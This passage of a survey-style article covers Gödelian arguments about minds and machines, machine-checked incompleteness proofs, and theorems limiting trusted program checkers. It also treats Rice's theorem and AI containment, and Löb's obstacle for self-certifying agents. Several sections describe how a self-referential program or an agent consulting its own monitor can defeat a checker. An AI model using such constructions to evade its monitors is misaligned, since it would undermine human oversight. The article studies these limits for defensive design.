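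There is little evidence that people have this ability. Mathematicians recognise names for some large ordinals, including those Gentzen used to prove PA consistent, but programs can list those names too. Lucas replies that he does not need to recognise every name, only to find the next one after the mechanist's. In Kleene's notation, this means calculating a power of two. Wrigley answers that the mechanist may name a machine without proving that its system belongs to the series, so Lucas would have to establish this himself before safely taking the next step.

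Lucas also objects that we beg the question if we assume that people cannot recognise all the names just because machines cannot. This is fair, but he cannot assume that they can, either. He correctly points out that Turing counted recognising a name as a step of intuition. But Turing described intuitive judgments as "often but by no means invariably correct", and Lucas needs judgments that are always correct. If judgments that are often correct were enough, machines could qualify too, since a program trained on examples can also make good guesses without giving a proof.

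A more modest suggestion is that someone with enough time and memory could recognise any given name, even if nobody could recognise them all. Wrigley replies that more time and memory might only take people further along the path they are already on, which could be one that never reaches some truths. Wrigley concludes that there are truths of arithmetic no human could prove, though nobody could recognise an example, because if we could tell that a statement expressed the consistency of a genuine stage, we would already know that it was true.

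Wrigley admits that this is not a deductive proof, and the lack of evidence for an ability does not show that people lack it. A finite test could not settle the matter either, because for any finite list of numbers some program correctly identifies which ones are names. But an organisation choosing between human and machine overseers has no reason to count on an ability that nobody has been able to demonstrate.

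### Whether an AI system is a formal system

A program that lists the theorems of PA is stuck inside its axioms, but a language model is not. Its program calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, and the instructions for doing so are not axioms about numbers. A user can ask the model to reason in PA, then to assume Con(PA) as well, and then to switch to set theory, all without changing the program.

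This does not affect Lucas's first premise, that every machine corresponds to a formal system. In an essay in Studia Semiotyczne's *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020), Krajewski notes that every attempt so far to define an abstract machine has produced something equivalent to a Turing machine. Learning does not change this, because if a company retrains a model by a fixed procedure on fixed data, one larger program includes the model both before and after retraining. Neither do tools such as calculators and proof checkers, which are programs too. When a system receives messages from people, its output depends on more than its program, but a Turing machine given a record of the messages could still reproduce everything it did.

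Errors do affect the second premise, that the machine is consistent. If a chatbot contradicts itself, Gödel's theorem does not rule out that it will assert the Gödel sentence of its corresponding system. But it might print that sentence along with many false ones, which would not show any insight into the sentence's truth.

Daniel Dennett, Douglas Hofstadter and others raised a related objection, that Lucas had confused a machine's basic operations with the statements it produces. Lucas answered that a compiler, which translates a programming language into machine code, preserves an exact match between the two levels. But this match does not make the statements consistent. A chatbot can get a multiplication problem wrong even if the chips that run it do every multiplication correctly.

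Some writers nevertheless model AI systems as formal theories. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) does this for a series of growing generative models and applies theorems about truth and provability to the theories. These theorems limit what each theory can prove, but they limit what a model can assert only if the model asserts nothing beyond what its theory can prove.

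A company could make a model behave in this way by letting it publish a mathematical statement only after a proof checker has confirmed a proof from the axioms of ZFC set theory. If ZFC is consistent, the published statements would never contradict one another and would never include Con(ZFC). The model could still argue for Con(ZFC) in conversation, for example by citing ZFC's long record without a contradiction. The limit would come from the publication rule, so a human mathematician who followed the rule could not publish Con(ZFC) either.

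Lucas's remaining premise is that a person can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. Nothing about how AI systems work supports this. In this example, the person would have to know that ZFC is consistent, and the model could give the same evidence for that as the person could.

### Machine-checked proofs of the incompleteness theorems

Computers can also check the reasoning by which Gödel showed that a system leaves out some truth. Natarajan Shankar began this work in 1986, and several other researchers have since produced machine-checked proofs of the incompleteness theorems. Russell O'Connor's version assumed several facts that the second theorem needs, and Lawrence Paulson's proof of that theorem used finite sets in place of arithmetic. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) prove both theorems in Lean, working entirely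 within arithmetic. As far as they know, nobody had done this in full before.

Their version of the first theorem applies even to extensions of a system called R₀, which has no general laws of addition or multiplication. R₀ contains particular facts such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 ≠ 3, and for each number it specifies which numbers are smaller. The second theorem needs a system with some induction. Proving it directly in Lean would have meant handling "a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system". Saitou and Noguchi avoided most of this work by reasoning about the structures in which the axioms hold instead of writing out formal derivations. They finished both proofs in September 2024, without any AI-generated code.

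They also proved that for every suitable system, there is a true statement about the whole numbers that the system does not prove. The result assumes that the system is sound for simple statements of the form "there is a number such that...". Lean's own logic is strong enough to prove that PA meets this assumption, so a program can confirm, from outside PA, that PA does not prove some true statement. People wrote the proof, but checking it does not require an outside view that machines lack. Lean's own logic has the same kind of limit.

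AI systems can now write such proofs as well. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, reports that Claude produced a complete proof of the second theorem for a system of arithmetic due to Alonzo Church. The proof is about 50,000 lines of code for Agda, another proof checker. Coquand worked with Claude throughout but wrote none of the code. The proof followed an outline in lecture notes from 1963, and Claude and Coquand had to reconstruct several arguments the notes left implicit.

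Reproducing a known theorem is easier than finding out whether an unfamiliar system is consistent, and even the easier task did not go smoothly.

In Coquand's experiment, Claude first worked autonomously from a different paper, but this attempt failed because of a false lemma. Coquand reports that the resulting code proved a statement that looked like Gödel's theorem but was mathematically unrelated to it. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone still has to check that this is the statement they wanted to prove.

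## Programs that a trusted checker cannot classify

Lucas and Penrose tried to show that people surpass every machine in mathematics. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, the computer scientists Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved a narrower result that seems closer to an overseer's work. For any program that checks other programs, never gives a wrong answer and has its users' trust, they construct a problem that the users can solve with a short proof but the checker cannot solve. Their argument assumes that the checker is accurate, so it avoids the gap in Lucas's argument, which required him to claim to know that the machine was consistent.

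### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

The theorem concerns AI systems that either answer a question or abstain, for example by printing "don't know". A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, so one that always abstains is accurate. People *trust* a system if they assume it is accurate. Their assumption may rest on a proof, tests or both, and it may be false. A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

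This last definition is much stricter than ordinary usage. A system that settled every open question in mathematics would still fail it if a person could solve one contrived puzzle that the system never could. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that, under these definitions, no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time.

### A program that runs its own checker

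Their main example is a checker, A, that reads the text of a program and tries to tell whether the program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. A outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest version, A always finishes and always gives the same answer about the same program. Panigrahy and Sharan then write a program that takes no input, which they call Gödel_program:

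1. Run A on the text of Gödel_program.
2. If the answer is "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

A program can obtain its own text by much the same technique that lets a Gödel sentence refer to itself. Line 1 always finishes, because A does. If A answers "well-behaved", line 2 makes the program run forever, so the answer is wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer. Any other answer leads to line 3, where the program stops. So if A is accurate, Gödel_program is well-behaved, and the answer "not well-behaved" would also be wrong. An accurate A can therefore only answer "don't know".

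Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from this reasoning that the program stops. A cannot output the same conclusion without making it false. Gödel's proof has the same form, with consistency in place of accuracy.

Some checkers run forever on certain programs or choose their answers partly at random. For these, Panigrahy and Sharan use a version of Gödel_program that examines traces, which are complete step-by-step records of a checker's runs. It takes a program P and a supposed trace T as input:

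1. Check whether T is a genuine trace of A examining P. If it is not, stop.
2. If T does not end with the answer "well-behaved", stop.
3. Otherwise, run P with P and T as its input, and output the word "Not" followed by whatever P outputs.

The first two steps always finish, because a trace has finite length. The program reaches step 3 only if A has classified P as well-behaved, and if A is accurate, P then stops. So if A is accurate, Gödel_program stops on every input.

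If A called Gödel_program well-behaved on some run, we could give Gödel_program its own text and the trace of that run. In step 3 it would run itself on the same input and add "Not" to the front of the result. Its output would then have to be "Not" followed by that same output, which is impossible. So an accurate A has zero probability of calling Gödel_program well-behaved.

### Deadlines, harmful actions and probabilities

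In practice, a checker has limited time to answer. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore also consider whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps T, such as a billion. They construct a program that runs the checker to ask whether the program itself stops within T steps. If the checker answers "does not stop within T steps", the program stops. Otherwise it runs forever.

Let c be the small, fixed number of steps the program spends outside the checker. If the checker took at most T − c steps to answer "does not stop within T steps", the program would stop in time and the answer would be wrong. The answer "stops within T steps" would also be wrong, because the program would then run forever. An accurate checker that runs for at most T − c steps must therefore abstain. But anyone who assumes the checker is accurate has a short proof that the program does not stop within T steps, and the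 proof is no longer when T is a trillion than when it is a billion. The program could stop only after the checker had answered that it would not stop in time, and an accurate checker's answer would be correct.

In this version the person saves time, but the checker could eventually reach the same truth. With slightly more than T steps, the checker could run the program for T steps and report that the program had not stopped. Panigrahy and Sharan use the same construction to show that an accurate checker must sometimes abstain on questions about planning and about whether a route exists through a network, since a running program can be treated as a route from one state of the computer to another.

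The construction also works for harmful actions. Suppose a program runs the checker on itself to find out whether it will ever delete a company's production database. If the answer is "never", the program deletes the database. Otherwise it stops without touching anything. An accurate checker therefore cannot answer "never", even though the program never deletes the database. The theorem requires that the checker always finishes. It also requires that the checker does nothing harmful while it runs, because otherwise any program that ran it would do harm too.

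Checkers that give probabilities face a similar limit. Panigrahy and Sharan call a checker calibrated if, whenever it answers "stops" with some probability, the program's actual probability of stopping is within 0.25 of that figure, and likewise for "does not stop". Their program runs the checker on its own code many times to estimate whether it answers "stops" more than half the time. If so, the program runs forever, and if not, it stops. The program almost never stops if the checker answers "stops" 80% of the time, and almost always stops if the checker does so 30% of the time, so the checker is badly wrong in both cases. At exactly 50%, the estimate usually never settles, so the program rarely stops.

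A calibrated checker therefore never answers "stops", even though the program stops with probability at least 99%. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the checker must always abstain. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because their definition also allows the checker to answer "does not stop" up to a quarter of the time.

### Whether the advantage is human

The proof that Gödel_program stops does not require a human. A second checker, B, given the assumption that A is accurate, can go through the same steps and output "well-behaved". B has its own Gödel_program, which A could classify if given the assumption that B is accurate. Neither A nor B could classify a program that runs both checkers and loops forever if either outputs "well-behaved", but a third checker could.

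A program's behavior can also depend on a human's verdict. For example, one program shows its own code to a reviewer and waits an hour for a reply. It runs forever if the reviewer types "It will stop", and otherwise it stops. A reviewer who never gives a false verdict cannot type "It will stop". A colleague or a machine that assumes the reviewer is accurate can prove that the program stops. The reviewer is in the same position as Lucas with Whiteley's sentence, which everyone else could assert without contradiction.

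The reviewer can still know the answer privately by reasoning, "I am not going to type those words, so the program will stop." This does not distinguish people from machines either, because a language model could reach the same conclusion in its intermediate reasoning and still give "don't know" as its final answer. The theorem limits only the verdict that the program uses.

The human proof also fails if trust in A is misplaced. Suppose A has a bug and answers "well-behaved" when it examines Gödel_program. The program then runs forever, and everyone who trusted A has reached a false conclusion from a false assumption. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition allows for mistaken trust, but their theorem applies only to systems that are accurate. An overseer usually has to find out whether a checker is accurate, and the theorem does not help with that.

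In the simplest version, nobody needs to trust A. Gödel_program takes no input and A always finishes, so any person or machine can run the program and see whether it stops. The version with traces has infinitely many possible inputs, so running it on some of them cannot settle the question, and the proof must assume that A is accurate.

Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that the advantage is uniquely human. They distinguish their theorem from the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, saying that they do not aim to separate human reasoning from every AI system. They do not argue that human reasoning is strictly superior, and note that it is error-prone and limited by people's resources. They accept that a checker could solve a vast number of interesting problems despite failing on the ones they construct.

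They argue that training a new checker, A′, to recognise A's Gödel_program "only pushes the problem one step further", because A′ has a Gödel_program of its own. Lucas said much the same about machines that add statements of their own consistency. The argument is correct, but it gives people no advantage over machines. Training the human reviewer to recognise the program that waits for their verdict would not help either, because the reviewer still could not type the correct answer.

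Any person or machine outside the system in question has this advantage. An organisation can get it by using a second checker whose verdict does not affect the program being examined. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs which call their own checkers may not be far-fetched once AI systems have general abilities. For example, an agent that could consult its monitor before acting could make its behaviour depend on the monitor's answer. This is a reason to keep the monitor separate from the agent, which does not require a human monitor.

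### Rice's theorem and the containment of AI

Panigrahy and Sharan's constructions are closely related to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others do not, no single program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. Whether a program ever prints the word "delete" is undecidable, for example. The theorem does not cover properties of how a program is written or how long it takes to run, and a checker can decide whether a program is more than 100 lines long by counting the lines.

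Rice's theorem implies that every checker for such a property must give a wrong answer, abstain or never finish on at least one program. Panigrahy and Sharan add that if the checker is accurate, a person or machine that trusts it has a short proof of the answer that the checker cannot give for one such program.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. It supposes that a program can decide whether any given program will harm humans when it runs on a given input. From any program and input, one can then build a new program that runs the original on that input in isolation and afterwards does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when the original one stops. A perfect detector of harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing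 proved no program can do.

To apply this result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program and can act in the world. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it in every situation, where containing it means preventing it from acting when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise. A strategy that blocked every action would prevent all harm and would be easy to program, but it would not count as containment because it would also block harmless actions.

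Alfonseca and colleagues infer that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They do not distinguish between approving a harmful program and refusing a harmless one. A checker that approves a program only when it has a proof of safety need never approve a harmful one, as long as the proofs rest on true assumptions about what the program can do. Its only errors would be refusals of harmless programs. How much those refusals matter depends on how many useful programs the checker can approve, and Rice's theorem does not determine that number.

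*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to whether an AI model does what people intended. It assumes that people have already written a perfect judge, a program that decides whether any single output is acceptable for a given input. Even then, no verifier can tell, for every possible model, whether all its outputs would pass the judge. The proof uses a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model produces an unacceptable output for some input, and if it is "misaligned", the model produces only acceptable outputs, so the verifier is wrong either way. This model is essentially Gödel_program with a verifier that must always return a verdict.

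Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers AI systems that rewrite their own code. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He adds that supervising the first AI with a second would not solve this problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and would have the same problem. A human supervisor would end this regress only if people were exempt from the limits that apply to programs.

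### Whether people are exempt

Rice's theorem limits what programs can decide. If people could recognise truths that no program can, they might be able to decide questions about AI systems that no program can decide.

A strong enough Gödelian argument would have shown that humans can classify these programs. By Koellner's reasoning, someone who could always tell whether a formal system is consistent could also tell whether any given program would ever delete a database. Such an overseer could do what Alfonseca and colleagues prove no algorithm can do.

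Even if Lucas had shown that, for every machine, people can recognise at least one truth the machine cannot prove, it would not follow that people can classify every program.

Lucas and Penrose did not establish even the weaker claim, so their arguments give no reason to exempt human overseers from Rice's theorem. The theorem applies to people if some program could reproduce every verdict they would ever give, which nobody has proved or refuted. But it certainly applies to reviewers who follow a written procedure precise enough for a computer to carry out, and an organisation has no reason to rely on other reviewers being exempt.

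Alfonseca and colleagues give an example in which people had no obvious advantage. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts with a blank tape and writes as many symbols as any machine with the same number of internal states can write before stopping. A related problem is to find the most steps a machine of a given size can take before it stops. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To show that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping, researchers had to prove that the machines still running after that many steps would never stop. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, there were about 40 machines that researchers believed would run forever, but they could not prove it. Each machine could be described in a few lines, but nobody could tell just by looking at it whether it would stop.

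*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since solved the problem by proving, with the proof checker Coq, that 47,176,870 is the maximum. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes the programs the collaboration wrote to do this, called deciders, which output HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Each decider is designed to recognise one kind of machine that runs forever, and it can leave the rest to other deciders. No program can decide for every Turing machine whether it stops, but people and programs together settled every case the proof needed.

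### Programs designed for checking

The work on five-state machines illustrates the main objection to the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved far more complicated programs correct, including an operating system.

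Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, adds that Rice's theorem does not cover properties that depend on a program's use of time or memory. Alfonseca and colleagues had used the theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether a machine is intelligent. Fox objects that speed is plausibly part of intelligence, since people would have been less impressed by ChatGPT if it had taken a year to answer each question. The objection shows only that Rice's theorem does not settle the question, which may still be undecidable. But some time-limited questions about safety are decidable. For example, a computer can check whether a program deletes a file within a million steps on a given input by simulating it for a million steps.

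Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the suggestion that engineers use restricted kinds of programs that are easier to verify. They reply that to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change, a superintelligence would need the state of the world as input and a programming language that can express any computation. CSER answers that a system able to run any program need not run arbitrary ones, and that engineers could design it not to. People with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but they choose which ones to carry out.

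CSER's answer is logically correct, but it has become harder to apply because coding agents now routinely write and run new programs. To apply it, a developer has to specify which programs the agent may run and what those programs may do. CSER also acknowledges that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

Melo and colleagues stress that their result is about arbitrary AI models, and they propose building systems from parts with proven properties. They start with feed-forward neural networks, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers and therefore always finish. If the input has a fixed length, there are finitely many possible inputs, so a computer could in principle try them all and run the judge on each output. This is infeasible in practice because, at 8 bits per character, there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible prompts of 100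 characters.

Some methods can avoid trying every input, but they have limits too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that verifying alignment over all inputs is NP-hard even for feed-forward networks, which means no known method is fast in every case. The paper adds that some restricted systems and properties may still be easy to verify.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) examines whether any permitted input to a network with layers only four units wide leads to an output in a specified set. For a feed-forward network, this question is NP-complete, so a computer can always answer it eventually, though it may take a very long time. If the network runs in a loop, with each output becoming the next input, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, and whether it ever reaches the specified set becomes undecidable.

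AI agents also run in loops. Melo and colleagues explain that a language model produces text piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers limit the answer's length. An agent adds an outer loop, in which the model acts, observes the result and acts again. Even if each call to the model finishes, this loop may run forever unless developers also stop it after a fixed number of steps.

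Melo and colleagues claim that once a system is certain to stop, its other properties become decidable too. This is true if there are finitely many possible inputs, but not in general. For example, a program can take a whole number n, test Lagarias's inequality for n, and report any exception. It stops on every input, and it reports an exception for some n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is false. We can therefore know that the program always stops without knowing whether it ever reports an exception.

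Even with finitely many inputs, a question about a program can be decidable but infeasible to check. Every real computer has finite memory, so a larger computer could in principle examine all its possible states, but a single megabit of memory has about 2^1,000,000 of them, far too many to examine in practice. Melo and colleagues therefore want designers to impose limits small enough to make checking feasible, and they note that a system certain to stop may still be misaligned.

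Melo and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to run the judge on each output before the system releases it. If the judge rejects the output, the system substitutes a fixed reply that the judge accepts. As long as the model and the judge always finish, every released output passes the judge. This works even for the adversarial model that defeats every verifier, because the judge examines one output at a time and does not have to predict the others. The researchers recognise that writing the judge is the hard part. No one has a program that can tell for every action whether it will harm people, and a judge that examines outputs separately may miss harm that results from several of them together.

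A simple checker can be enough for narrower dangers. For example, a company can protect its production database by preventing its coding agent from deleting anything without an engineer's approval. The company then has to check the small program that enforces this rule and make sure that every route to the database goes through it. It doesn't have to work out whether the agent will ever try to delete the database, so this approach can work even if the agent is impossible to analyse.

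Programmers can also write code that is easy to check. Suppose a checker approves a program only if every loop has a limit fixed before it starts and no procedure calls itself. Every program that meets these conditions stops, so the checker is never wrong when it approves one. It rejects some programs that would also have stopped, and programmers have to rewrite them. It also rejects its own Gödel program, which contains an unlimited loop, but nothing useful is lost because that program's only purpose is to defeat the checker.

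## Why no reasoner can certify itself or a stronger system

A checker that approves a program only after proving it safe is no more reliable than the formal system it uses. An inconsistent system would prove every program safe. Somebody therefore has to vouch for the system, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits an overseer's ability to do so. The limit applies to any person or machine whose proofs all belong to a single formal system, such as a reviewer who accepts only proofs from a fixed list of axioms.

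### Which systems can prove which others consistent

Suppose an overseer works in a consistent system S, with enough arithmetic for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to apply, and wants to prove that the system an AI uses, W, is consistent. Suppose the overseer can also prove in S that every theorem of S is a theorem of W. Any contradiction in S would then also be in W, so a proof in S that W is consistent would yield a proof in S that S is consistent, which the theorem rules out. The overseer therefore cannot prove in S that W is consistent, whether W is S itself or a stronger system.

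The overseer has to know that W contains S, because a system can prove that a set of axioms is consistent without being able to prove that those axioms are its own. For example, a list could go through the axioms of PA in order and include each one only if it and all the axioms before it are consistent together. PA proves that the listed axioms are consistent, since the list stops before any contradiction. PA is in fact consistent, so the list contains every axiom of PA. But PA cannot prove that the list is complete, so this is not a proof of Con(PA).

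Weaker systems are easier to certify. The set theory ZFC proves Con(PA), and PA proves the consistency of any system made from finitely many of its own axioms. But a system does not always prove the consistency of a weaker one. The system ACA₀ adds sets of numbers to PA but proves nothing new about the numbers themselves, so, like PA, it does not prove Con(PA).

Two overseers cannot avoid the limit by vouching for each other. Suppose system S proves that W is consistent, and W proves that S is consistent. Someone working in S can then reason that if S contained a contradiction, W could prove this by calculation. W would then contradict itself, since it also proves that S is consistent. But S proves that W is consistent, so S must be consistent too. S has now proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The same argument applies to W, so both systems are inconsistent,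 and a company whose two theorem-proving systems had certified each other in this way could rely on neither.

These results concern proof, and an overseer may have other good reasons to believe a system is consistent. But if the overseer adds this belief to S as an axiom, the enlarged system has the same limit.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result. Let A be any statement, and let "provable" mean provable in S. Löb's theorem states:

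If S proves "if A is provable, then A", then S proves A.

This is surprising because "if A is provable, then A" sounds like a harmless expression of confidence in S. The proof uses Gödel's method to construct a sentence L that S proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then A". Suppose that S proves "if A is provable, then A". We can then reason in S:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then A" is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
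2. If L is provable, a calculation can confirm this, so "L is provable" is also provable.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together make A provable. Since we have "if A is provable, then A", it follows that A.
4. We have now shown that if L is provable, then A. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L.
5. Since L is provable, step 4 gives us A.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is "0 = 1". Con(S) is the statement that 0 = 1 is not provable in S. Since S proves that 0 is not 1, Con(S) is equivalent in S to "if 0 = 1 is provable in S, then 0 = 1". If S proved Con(S), it would also prove this conditional, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent S therefore does not prove Con(S).

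Löb's theorem also explains why S cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. If it could, it would prove "if A is provable, then A" for every statement A, including false ones, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove every A. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself about a statement "except when it already knows the answer".

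This difficulty does not arise for a proof that somebody has written out. For any particular number n, S proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A", because either n codes such a proof, and A is a theorem of S, or it does not, and S can show this by calculation. So an overseer working in S can infer A from a written proof of A, but cannot, in general, infer A from the statement that a proof exists.

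### An overseer with arithmetic and an AI with set theory

Suppose an overseer accepts PA and nothing stronger, while an AI system reasons in ZFC and proves that a program never reaches a forbidden state. The overseer can have a computer check every step of the proof, which establishes that the conclusion follows from the axioms of ZFC. PA proves that the conclusion follows from those axioms, because this is a fact about a finite string of symbols.

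A ZFC proof of a conclusion about the program does not by itself establish that the conclusion is true. Because the conclusion says that something never happens, PA proves that it is true if ZFC is consistent. But ZFC proves every theorem of PA when numbers are represented as sets, and PA proves that it does. So PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, and the overseer needs some other reason to accept this, such as ZFC's long record without a contradiction. The overseer can instead ask for a proof that uses only the axioms of PA.

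Sometimes no such proof exists, as with Goodstein sequences. To form one, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, then replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41 and takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps to reach 0. ZFC proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but PA does not. If the AI system proved in ZFC that a program computing these sequences always stops, the overseer could check the proof but could not replace it with one in PA. The consistency of ZFC would not be enough to justify the conclusion either, because a consistent system can prove that a process stops when it does not.

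PA still proves, for each starting number, that the sequence reaches 0. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) includes this among several examples where PA also proves that it has a proof for every starting number. An overseer who believes that PA proves only truths can therefore conclude, without relying on set theory, that every sequence reaches 0. PA lacks only the step from "PA proves each case" to "each case is true".

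### Trusting an equally strong successor

Löb's theorem became a topic in AI safety through Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), which they developed partly at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They studied AI agents that build other agents much like themselves, repeating a pattern as tiles do.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in S that the action is safe, and is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can prove that the successor will take an action only if S proves the action safe. To approve the successor, it must infer "the action is safe" from "S proves that the action is safe", even for actions it has not examined. By Löb's theorem, S proves this implication only for actions that it already proves safe. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

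The agent could approve a successor with a weaker system, but as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, each agent would then have to use a weaker system than the last. Take the series PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, in which each system adds the statement that the one before it is consistent. If safety only means never reaching a forbidden state, an agent that uses PA₁₀ can approve one that uses PA₉, since Con(PA₉) is an axiom of PA₁₀. The second agent can approve one that uses PA₈, and so on. The eleventh uses plain PA and can approve only successors with systems weaker than PA. A designer would want later agents to be at least as capable as earlier ones.

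Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, shows that the same problem arises even when a machine only programs an assistant to search for proofs in S and report when it finds one. Even if the machine has established that the assistant follows the rules perfectly, it cannot act on a report that a statement is provable. It has to obtain the proof and check it line by line, although it has already established that the check will succeed.

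The simplest remedy is to change the rule for acting so that if a proof of A permits an action, a proof of "A is provable" permits it too. This deals with the assistant's reports, but not with every case, because the machine may prove that every case of a general claim is provable without being able to prove the claim itself, as happens with Goodstein sequences in PA. Weaver shows that every consistent system S containing PA has this gap. Someone working in S can reason about any given number by cases. If the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S, a calculation in S shows this. If it does, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the number does not code such a proof. S can therefore prove that it proves every case of its own consistency, but it cannot prove the general statement.

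Weaver's own solution adds the notion of an assertible statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. It lacks the general principle that assertible statements are true, because that would lead to a contradiction through the sentence "This sentence is not assertible". The designers must therefore decide for themselves to let the machine act on assertible statements. Weaver proves that this will never lead the machine to accept a false statement of arithmetic if S is sound, but the machine cannot prove that S is sound.

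Others have given up the demand for proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch results in which agents that maximise expected utility approve successors like themselves. Such an agent can judge that its successor is very likely to choose well, but this judgement is only as reliable as the agent's probabilities. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a procedure for making estimates from incomplete arguments might also be able to trust itself, but adds that nobody yet has a clear picture of how it would work. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) keeps to logic but changes the rules for knowledge and belief, because the standard ones become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning.

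*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats a human trying to build a trustworthy AI system and an agent trying to trust its future selves as two cases of delegation. If the human's reasoning belongs to a formal system, Löb's theorem applies to them as it does to any such reasoner, and prevents them from proving in general that a machine using the same system proves only truths.

The obstacle matters less in practice than these examples may suggest, because present AI systems come from statistical learning and act without waiting for proofs. Their developers test each new model, and can do so even if it is stronger than the last. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the Löbian obstacle as a reason a self-improving system cannot fully certify its successor. The paper accepts approximate trust over a limited period instead, and concludes that the obstacle restricts self-improvement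 without preventing it.

### Artemov's challenge

In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), the logician Sergei Artemov rejects the usual conclusion that a system cannot prove its own consistency. He argues that Peano arithmetic can do so once we state consistency properly. He concludes that this undercuts the Lucas–Penrose argument, which relies on machines having this limitation, and that it removes a supposed barrier to AI systems that verify themselves.

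Artemov represents the consistency of PA as an endless list of statements: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. To prove such a list, Artemov uses what he calls a selector proof. It has two parts:

- a program, the selector, that takes any number n and produces a proof in PA of statement n on the list;
- a single proof in PA that the program always succeeds.

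Mathematicians often argue this way without naming it. For example, a textbook proof of another form of induction gives a method for deriving each case of that form from one of PA's induction axioms.

Artemov's selector takes a derivation in PA and measures the complexity of its formulas. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical statements, but for each level of complexity there is a formula that defines truth up to that level. The selector uses a truth definition that covers the whole derivation. It then proves that the axioms used are true by this definition, that each step preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. PA proves that this method works for every derivation.

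Nobody disputes the mathematics, and Artemov accepts that PA still does not prove Con(PA). Selector proofs do not give PA any new theorems. *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) uses an observation by Gadsby to explain why selector proofs do not conflict with Gödel's theorem. If all the selector's proofs used one fixed, finite set of PA's axioms, PA could turn them into a proof of the general statement. But Artemov's selector requires more and more axioms as the derivations become more complicated, so PA cannot combine the selector's proofs in this way.

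The dispute is about whether the list or the single statement Con(PA) expresses consistency. Artemov points out that the axioms of PA hold for the ordinary whole numbers and also in non-standard models, which have extra, infinite elements after 0, 1, 2 and the rest. In some of these models Con(PA) is false, because an infinite element counts as the code for a proof of 0 = 1. That element does not correspond to any real derivation, since real derivations are finite. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than the claim that no real derivation ends in 0 = 1.

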